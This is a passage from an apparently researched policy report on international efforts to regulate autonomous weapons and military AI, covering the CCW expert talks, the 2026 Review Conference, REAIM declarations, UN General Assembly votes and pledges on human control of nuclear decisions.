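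- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

Israel's radar-hunting munition, the Harpy, is a useful test. Israel sold Harpys to China in the 1990s, and China has since displayed its own very similar weapon, the ASN-301. A Harpy launched with no means of recall arguably has the first three characteristics, because it is lethal, acts alone after launch and cannot be stopped. China could reply that the crew took part in the process by choosing the search area. But the Harpy homes on signals that match a stored list of radars, so it does not attack regardless of target, and it does not learn.

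The Harpy therefore falls outside the definition if a weapon must have all five characteristics. Outside analysts usually read the paper this way, although its wording leaves some doubt. On that reading, almost every real weapon falls outside the definition, and an engineer could exclude even an indiscriminate, self-modifying weapon by adding a stop command. The ban would also change little in law, since weapons that cannot distinguish between targets are already illegal. It would change little in practice either, because no commander would want a weapon that kills at random, cannot be stopped and behaves in ways its makers did not foresee.

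In July 2022 China submitted another paper, which divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. China would prohibit the unacceptable ones, which have the same five characteristics. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always stay under human control. They must allow people to suspend them at any time, and must be able to comply with the law on distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm and taking precautions.

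Some weapons fit neither category. A Harpy that nobody can recall is not unacceptable, because it selects its targets and does not learn, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Applied literally, the requirement that a weapon can be suspended "at any time" would be stricter than the American directive, which allows a weapon to continue without contact within set limits. It would also be hard to meet in the heavy jamming that both sides expect around Taiwan. China has not explained how it would classify weapons that fit neither category, including its own ASN-301.

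Beijing may have drafted the definition this narrowly so that it could support a ban in principle without giving up anything its armed forces want. Or it may have wanted to concentrate on the machines that frighten people most and leave the rest to ordinary military law. The second explanation would be easier to believe if China had published rules for the weapons it calls acceptable. But other states could still hold China to one idea in the 2022 paper, that someone must always be able to stop the weapon.

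### American and Russian objections

The United States agrees that some autonomous weapons are unlawful. In 2023 it proposed draft articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles ruled out weapons designed to attack civilians, for instance, and called on states to ensure that people could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, partly by limiting its targets and where and for how long it operates. The articles largely applied existing law to a new technology. The 14 sponsors of a rival draft protocol, most of them Latin American, wanted new, binding rules built around meaningful human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the sponsors.

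The disagreement is partly about whether the existing law has a gap. The law already requires those who plan an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm and take precautions, but it does not specify how much a commander must know about a target that the weapon will choose an hour later. American officials think the answer depends on circumstances, and that a weapon searching empty ocean for warships needs less supervision than one over a town. Austria worries that, without a common rule, each government will interpret the law in its own way.

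In a working paper of November 4, 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarizes, the United States also argued for a non-binding instrument on practical grounds. States could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, since treaties often take years to enter into force. But states could also easily weaken such an instrument when revising it, and they would break no law by departing from it.

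Russia went further in September, telling the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons had large advantages for complying with humanitarian law. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide the "forms and methods" for itself. An earlier Russian paper, cited by the legal news site Jurist, argued that the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

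The United States and Russia oppose a treaty for similar reasons but want different things from the talks. In September the Americans asked for a longer mandate, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. They also wanted the group to elaborate "what specific measures states should implement". If Russia is serious about leaving the methods to each state, it could object even to a voluntary document that lists such measures.

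### What the experts' text requires

The group's most recent mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let states discuss the content of a possible treaty without conceding that there would be one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented, so it became known as the rolling text.

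The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is a compromise between "judgement", the American term, and "control", which campaigners and many states prefer. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of either to vary. Under the practical measures the draft listed for states, a person has to assess the legal obligations, and commanders should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. The weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, a concern close to the "evolution" in China's definition.

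Under another measure, states should make sure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralize itself. Because of the "or", a munition that destroys itself after two hours would comply even if nobody could stop it during those two hours. Such a munition would fall outside China's 2022 category of acceptable weapons.

Delegations argued at length over the central phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes technical debates in September 2025 about its meaning. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation at a January 2026 consultation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for such control, and others complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. Türkiye took the opposite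 side on September 4, the last day of the experts' work, stating for the record that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The group adopted its report that night. By then the chair, the United States and Türkiye were all speaking of "control and human judgment", a phrase in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Italy, which welcomed the result, still referred to human judgment and control, exercised "directly or indirectly". The measure on stopping a weapon also became softer. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the measure, states should make deactivation or neutralization possible where feasible.

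The biggest advance was agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. The experts described it as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. They excluded cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the timing and the specific target or group of targets. The chair explained that such a group could be a particular formation those people have identified, but not a class of objects from which the system chooses. This explanation closely matches the American directive, which may help explain why the United States praised the wording.

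According to a United Nations transcript of the session, In den Bosch also stressed that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended it to do. The Harpy clearly falls within this description. A Patriot battery probably does too, even when its crew has chosen the mode that waits for "Confirm", because it can also fire without confirmation.

China joined the consensus on this description, although it covers far more weapons than China's own five characteristics do. China gave up little, because a weapon that fits the description is not automatically banned. The prohibitions in the December draft covered weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. Existing law already forbids the use of these weapons, and China can go on treating all others as acceptable.

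Several governments regretted how much the group had dropped to get agreement. Austria told the September meeting that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France listed points that were missing or unfinished, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters.

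The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, concluded that the experts had reaffirmed general principles but had not agreed on new prohibitions or restrictions. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behavior users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) assessed the draft's structure more favorably, calling its prohibitions, regulations and emphasis on people a valuable framework.

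### The Review Conference of November 2026

By early September, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. They included 70 of the convention's parties, more than half the total. The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, had to decide the next step, and delegates arrived with incompatible proposals. The most ambitious came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which said that states should settle the remaining disputes through negotiation instead of repeating old discussions. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, had proposed a slower timetable in October.

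| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of open legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also dropped the opening part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the convention was working.

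Around the middle of the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Higher figures circulate because groups count different things. Automated Decision Research has recorded 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since its monitoring began. The 98 figure is the better guide to this conference, but being open to negotiation does not commit a state to joining any resulting treaty.

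The talks ended just before five in the morning on Saturday, November 21. The final document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, asks the expert group to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The decision does not use the word "negotiate." During 2027 and 2028, the group is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

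Accounts differ on who prevented a treaty mandate. The Guardian, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), reported that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. A Swissinfo report, reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), singles out the United States among the opponents. Jurist names both countries. Both were among the five that had voted in October against a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Because Russia also objected, nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked a binding mandate alone, but the US proposal suggests that it would have.

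None of these accounts lists China among the countries that blocked the mandate. China had abstained on the October resolution. In September it had welcomed the experts' report, supported further development of rules within the convention, and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. Such a mandate could have been for a treaty, a voluntary code or more talks. China did not mention the protocol it had called for in 2018. With Russia and the United States already opposed, it did not have to say whether it would still accept a protocol or which weapons it should cover.

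Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result "a significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion and argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni expected the next phase to clarify which weapons the law prohibits and which it allows under regulation, according to a Chinese-language report from Russian state media, 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but it saw the large majority in favor as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots had urged states before the conference to reject any mandate with no specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources", and it criticized the agreed mandate as diluted.

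The wording gives some support to the Swiss view. The previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, whereas the new one covers the instrument itself and requires the group to address its legal force. The work will also end sooner than under the American proposal, which would have run until the next review conference in 2031. But the group must adopt its report by consensus, so any party that opposed a binding protocol in 2026 can keep a recommendation for one out of the 2028 report.

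The experts next meet from March 1 to 5, 2027, and their report is due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028. If that meeting takes place in November, as it usually does, it will coincide with the election of Trump's successor. A new president could drop American opposition to a treaty only after the group had finished its work. The Biden administration also opposed a treaty, so a change of party in the White House might make no difference.

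## Voluntary declarations and United Nations votes, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have also used two routes in which no country has a veto, unlike in Geneva, where a single objection can stop a text. Some have written declarations on military AI and invited others to sign, and some have put resolutions to a vote in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. A resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes in October or November, and then to the full Assembly, usually in December. The totals from the two votes differ slightly, mostly because some delegations miss one of them.

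Neither the declarations nor the resolutions create legal obligations. Governments can decline to sign a declaration or ignore a resolution they voted against. But signatures and votes are public, so they are useful evidence of which promises about human control the United States and China will accept, and whose proposals they will support.

### The American declaration of 2023

On February 16, 2023, the United States published a draft code of conduct for military AI and asked other governments to support it. The U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) called for accountability through "a responsible human chain of command and control" and listed twelve practices. One was that states should keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.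 The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had used almost the same words, so this was not a new commitment for the United States, but it would have been a substantial one for other nuclear powers.

The final version, published in November 2023 with ten measures, omitted the nuclear clause. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* prints that version with a commentary. Governments should review the legality of their military AI, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, and train personnel not to trust a system too readily. They should also test each system throughout its working life and be able to respond if it misbehaves, for example by switching it off. Much of the declaration resembles Directive 3000.09, and neither requires a person to approve each attack.

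The United States still held to the principle in the missing clause. It had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, and it accepted the wording again at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It probably dropped the clause to attract signatures. Almost none of the governments it was courting had nuclear weapons, and some, such as Austria's, were campaigning to outlaw them. Those governments would have had trouble signing a text about "sovereign decisions" to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul text addressed this by adding that the clause did not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

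About 30 states supported the final text at its launch. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the number at 47 later that month, and it reached 58 by late 2024. China and Russia did not join. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that they may have objected more to American authorship than to the substance of the text. China's remarks give this some support. At a summit in The Hague on the day the draft appeared, the Chinese ambassador, Tan Jian, said that countries should oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the United Nations. The declaration did not fit that position well, because it was an American text that other governments could join but had not negotiated.

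### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first of which was held in The Hague. Each summit has produced a voluntary text. At least fifty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text, the "Call to Action" of February 2023, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, was not invited.

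The Call to Action affirmed that people remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI in war. It also asked for human oversight, while acknowledging that people have limited time and capacity to provide it. It did not prohibit any weapon, define oversight or mention who decides on nuclear use. Because the text was general, the United States and China could both sign it without changing any program. They have not endorsed the same REAIM text since.

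The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". It asked states to maintain appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures relating to human judgment and control over the use of force. It also restored the nuclear clause that the United States had removed from its own declaration ten months earlier. RSIS counts more than 60 endorsements, including that of the United States. China sent a delegation but did not sign. Its foreign ministry said the delegation had set out Chinese principles on governing AI and that Beijing would stay open and constructive, but did not explain its objections to the text.

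The nuclear clause may have been the obstacle for China in Seoul. China was expanding its arsenal and early-warning system, and it has usually refused to discuss how either works. Yet two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the clause was the problem, China probably objected either to its scope, since the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, or to accepting it at a summit led by two American allies.

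The United States had also stepped back by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported beforehand that the American delegation would not drive the discussions as it had before. Of the 85 states attending, 35 signed the resulting "Pathways to Action" at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 states in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), well below the Seoul total. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, and neither appears to have given a public reason.

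The text was mild. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, thorough testing and training. Governments are also to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", a condition each government can interpret for itself. The text again omitted the nuclear clause. A commission of experts set up after the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorize nuclear use, but according to RSIS the summit did not take this up. Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, signed the text.

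Part of the fall in support had little to do with AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the quarrel over Greenland in particular, and the loss of momentum after Spain postponed the summit from 2025. Some observers blamed competition from the United Nations, which had taken up military AI in 2024. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions, to take the summits' ideas to more states. No host had come forward for a fourth summit when the third closed.

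### Votes on autonomous weapons and military AI

Austria and its co-sponsors introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York that were open to every UN member, not only parties to the convention that governs the Geneva talks. In May 2025, 96 states attended these consultations. The 2025 resolution called on the Geneva group to complete its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 resolution called for negotiations outright.

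The Dutch and South Korean resolutions cover military AI more broadly, including software that advises commanders. Mexico led a separate resolution in 2025 on AI in nuclear command and control. The table gives the vote totals in the full Assembly for 2023 to 2025. For 2026, it gives the number of states in favor, taken from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

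| Subject | Year | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Apparently yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026 | 163 in favor | No | Abstained | No |
| Military AI | 2024 | 159–2–5 | Yes | Yes | No |
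| Military AI | 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Yes | No |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | Abstained | No |

Russia has voted against all of these resolutions. It has long argued that the Geneva group is the proper place to discuss autonomous weapons, and it can block any result there. But it also opposed the resolutions on military AI, and Geneva has no comparable talks on military AI in general, so its objection cannot be only about the forum.

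The United States changed its votes on autonomous weapons and military AI after Trump returned to office. In 2025 it joined Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing the resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The same countries, except Belarus, also opposed the resolution on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation said this resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward a global system of governance.

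The resolution that drew this objection was modest. It arranged three days of informal discussion and asked UN officials to summarize them. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists separate votes on 14 of its paragraphs, none of which drew more than four votes against. But the American delegation objected to where the process might lead, and its concern had some basis, because the Assembly had gone from collecting opinions on autonomous weapons to calling for negotiations in three years. The Biden administration also opposed a treaty, but it could vote yes in 2023 and 2024 because those resolutions did not ask for one.

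The discussions took place in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. They were open to organizations as well as governments and were meant for exchanging views. Any agreement would require a later decision by the Assembly.

China has never voted against any of the resolutions. It abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023, when the United Nations recorded seven other abstentions in the First Committee, and again in 2025 and 2026. These abstentions fit its preference for making rules by consensus in Geneva. China voted for the military AI resolutions both times, although their sponsors were the two governments whose summit text it had declined to sign in Seoul. It therefore seems willing to support general statements on military AI when they come from the United Nations,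 where it has a recognized role and the United States does not set the terms.

### The vote on nuclear command and control

The vote most relevant to a US–China promise on nuclear weapons was on December 1, 2025, when the UN General Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems". The resolution passed with 118 votes in favor, about 50 fewer than the resolution on military AI received the same day.

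None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution, which said that people should control nuclear weapons. Six voted against it (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

According to RSIS, this is because nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to place conditions on their arsenals. That is probably part of the reason, but Britain, France and the United States had already placed a condition on themselves in their 2022 pledge, and all three had endorsed the nuclear clause in Seoul. Two differences between those texts and the resolution help explain their votes.

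The two texts differ in scope. The Seoul clause covers actions "critical" to informing and executing a decision, and leaves each government to judge which actions those are. The resolution covers command, control and communications systems as a whole. If software rerouted a launch order around a damaged relay station in a fraction of a second, a government could reasonably say that no person needed to approve that step and that the president still made the decision. It would be harder to say that the communications system stayed under human control at that moment, unless "oversight" includes an engineer reading the log afterward, which the resolution does not settle.

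The other difference is political. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. The nuclear powers regularly oppose resolutions based on that idea. Voting for this one would have meant endorsing a case for disarmament along with a safety measure.

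The resolution on AI drew nine votes against and 44 abstentions. On the same day, 50 states voted against "Reducing nuclear danger", an older resolution that asks nuclear-armed states to lower the risk of accidental use, according to Reaching Critical Will. Many governments that usually vote with Washington, London and Paris on nuclear questions were evidently unwilling to vote against human control, even if they would not vote for the AI resolution's version of it.

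*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, calls the resolution a cautious move toward reducing risk, but says its effect is limited by great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Russia and North Korea, which had made no public promise comparable to the one from Britain, France and the United States, voted the same way as those three countries.

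### Nuclear treaty conferences and the Manchester Compact

Parties to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, met in New York in April and May 2026 for a review conference. The conference has an advantage over the Assembly as a forum because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are all parties to the treaty, which already obliges them to pursue disarmament in good faith. The three Western powers had published their 2022 pledge on human control in a paper for the previous review conference. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprinted the main paragraphs of the Assembly's resolution, so delegates also had its new language available.

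There is no public sign that the conference agreed on any commitment about AI. The parties work by consensus, as in Geneva, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. Any of the five recognized nuclear powers could have blocked language as broad as the Assembly's, and four of them had voted against that language less than six months earlier.

States that reject nuclear weapons agreed more easily on human control. On December 4, 2026, the 75 states that have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference in New York with a call to keep nuclear weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers, which could act on the call, did not attend.

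Britain has proposed a broader agreement that would include the largest powers. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is specific to weapons or military decisions. A general promise of human oversight could extend to the armed forces, but governments often exempt national security from such promises, and the G20 deals mainly with economic policy. Adding weapons to the compact would probably make it harder to conclude, because the G20 works by consensus and its members include the United States, China and Russia.

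### How to read a refusal

A vote against a text on human control is weak evidence that a government wants machines to decide. Between 2022 and 2025, the United States pledged human control of nuclear decisions, proposed that others do the same, dropped the pledge from its own declaration, endorsed it in Seoul and voted against the General Assembly's version. Throughout, American officials said that people would make the decision. The texts differed in their wording and in the states involved, and from 2025 the administration's attitude to international rules on AI also changed.

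Abstentions are even harder to interpret. Explanations of vote can help, but a government may give a procedural reason because it is less embarrassing than the real one. China's statements about the proper forum are consistent with a willingness to accept real limits if states negotiated them by consensus. They are also consistent with China preferring consensus because it expects another state to block the limits. China's behavior would show which is true only if the United States and Russia stopped objecting and China had to choose whether to accept limits.

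A signature can be nearly as ambiguous. Türkiye endorsed the A Coruña principles, and seven months later it put its narrow reading of human control on record in Geneva. The two positions are compatible because the A Coruña text is general enough for both a state that wants a person to approve each strike and one that is content with a responsible commander. A long list of signatures on such a text shows agreement on the subject, but not how much human control the signatories have in mind.

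The United States signed the declarations in The Hague and Seoul but declined to sign the one in A Coruña, which was, if anything, less demanding on nuclear weapons. It also voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one a year later. The content changed little, so the reversals show that the administration objects to the process itself. An agreement negotiated directly with China would avoid that objection.

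### Norms without the largest powers

Optimists argue that a large majority can set an expectation that eventually influences the states that refused to join. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe how discussion of autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, while the UN secretary-general published a first report on AI in the military domain. Each new forum gives officials, lawyers and legislators in the reluctant countries more agreed language to cite.

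Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, looks for a model in the treaty that Latin American states drafted in Mexico City to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. They opened it for signature in 1967 without waiting for the five nuclear powers. Under an additional protocol, those powers could commit to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Britain ratified the protocol in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979.

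The comparison is limited because the Latin American governments were regulating territory they controlled, and could put the zone into effect by keeping their own commitments. The 118 states that voted for human control of nuclear command systems have no such systems, so compliance requires no change from them and gives the nuclear powers nothing in return.

The 1997 landmine ban shows that states outside a treaty may still restrict their use of a weapon, and that they can later relax those restrictions. The United States never joined, but for long periods it limited its use of antipersonnel mines. In 2024 it supplied them to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The norm had influenced armies most when they did not think they needed the mines.

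Lawyers would also hesitate to treat the Assembly's votes as proof of a binding custom. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered decades of resolutions condemning the use of nuclear weapons. It held that they showed deep concern but did not establish that states accepted a legal prohibition, because substantial numbers of states had voted against them or abstained. The 2025 resolution has the same weakness, and the states whose practice would count most all voted against it or abstained.

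The majority of states have more influence over autonomous weapons than over nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries build or buy armed drones, and the signatories at A Coruña include exporters such as South Korea and Türkiye. If enough of these countries required weapons to let an operator stop them, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to include the feature, and armies would gain experience of fighting with it. This could happen without American or Chinese consent. Human control of nuclear weapons depends on what nine governments do, and so far they have been more willing to promise it in their own statements than in texts that others put to a vote.

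## The Biden–Xi talks and the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions

### The three-power pledge of 2022

In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The promise is one line in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page paper they wrote for that summer's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six weeks earlier, Britain had promised in its defense AI strategy to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an American commission on AI had already recommended in 2021 that the main nuclear powers affirm that only people can authorize nuclear use, and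 that Washington discuss AI's effect on crises with both Russia and China.

The words "informing and executing" extend the pledge well beyond the final order to fire. Suppose software merged satellite and radar data and showed the president a 92% likelihood of an attack. If the pledge covered only the order, a president who read that number and chose to retaliate would have complied. But producing the number is itself an action critical to informing the decision, so under the pledge a person has to control it or at least take part. "Executing" covers what happens after the decision. If a computer received a valid code from the president and fired the missiles without any action by the launch crew, the government would have broken the pledge even though the president had made the decision.

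The pledge is loose, because each government judges which actions are "critical" and "involvement" could mean very little. It also does not mention AI, so it applies as much to a simple automatic relay as to a neural network. The three governments described it as "consistent with long-standing policy", which suggests that none of them had to change anything. In the same paper, they promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. That promise gets less attention, but it matters because a person who has two minutes to check a machine's assessment is involved without having much control.

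The three governments proposed these measures for the whole conference to endorse. The conference ended without a final document because Russia objected to passages about Ukraine. China did not adopt the pledge.

### What American law requires

The Biden administration repeated the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, but a posture review is a statement of policy that the next president can replace. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, proposed a law forbidding federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it.

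Congress did pass a milder provision in the defense act that Biden signed in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways AI might do so: through the functioning of the weapons, through the validation of messages from commanders, and by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". "Positive" means that somebody has to act for a weapon to fire, so an arrangement in which missiles launch unless an officer objects would not satisfy the principle.

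But the section covers less than the 2022 pledge. It protects the human role in carrying out the president's decision but does not mention human control of the information that leads to it. In a separate passage, Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks and strategic communications more secure, while asking for "particular care". The section is also a declaration of policy that uses "should", contains no penalty and does not require anyone to certify compliance.

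The Arms Control Association still cited this wording in July 2026. The following year's defense act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, but none of those analyzed in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) concerns nuclear decisions. Congress also seems to have been unsure what the armed forces intended. The House Armed Services Committee told the defense secretary to report by the end of 2025 on plans to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2026 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2025).

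According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would replace the "should" in current law with a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though the ban does not cover warning or targeting. The bill was not yet law in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on legislators to include robust guardrails in it.

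### Unofficial dialogues since 2019

American and Chinese experts discussed military AI several years before their governments did. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of meetings on AI and national security. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2. The participants are mostly scholars, retired officers and former officials, who speak only for themselves but usually tell their governments what they heard.

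In paired essays in December 2020, Allen and Fu described discussions about which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how much human oversight an attack needs. The group also spent a good deal of time on vocabulary, and in 2024 it published a working glossary of AI terms, meant to show where Americans and Chinese understood the same word differently.

Chinese and English terms differ in ways that matter for an agreement. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety probably has in mind systems that fail or escape control. A Chinese official may reasonably expect the same talks to cover threats to China's security, including American limits on chip sales. *Zizhu*, the usual word for "autonomous" in "autonomous weapon", also describes technology that a country develops without foreign help. "Human control" is harder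 still, because the two governments had no agreed meaning for it in either language.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva, also brought American, Chinese and other experts together to draft a code of conduct for military AI. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI at their next meeting. Kissinger had met Xi in Beijing that summer. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, revived an unofficial nuclear weapons dialogue in Shanghai in early 2024.

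It is hard to establish how much of this reached the officials who wrote the Lima statement. The experts could not commit the Chinese armed forces to anything, but they could show that Chinese participants were willing to discuss nuclear weapons and AI in the same meeting. Chinese officials were mostly unwilling to do so at that time.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. A few days earlier, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two leaders would pledge to ban the use of AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Other outlets repeated the story, and some commentators treated the ban as nearly certain.

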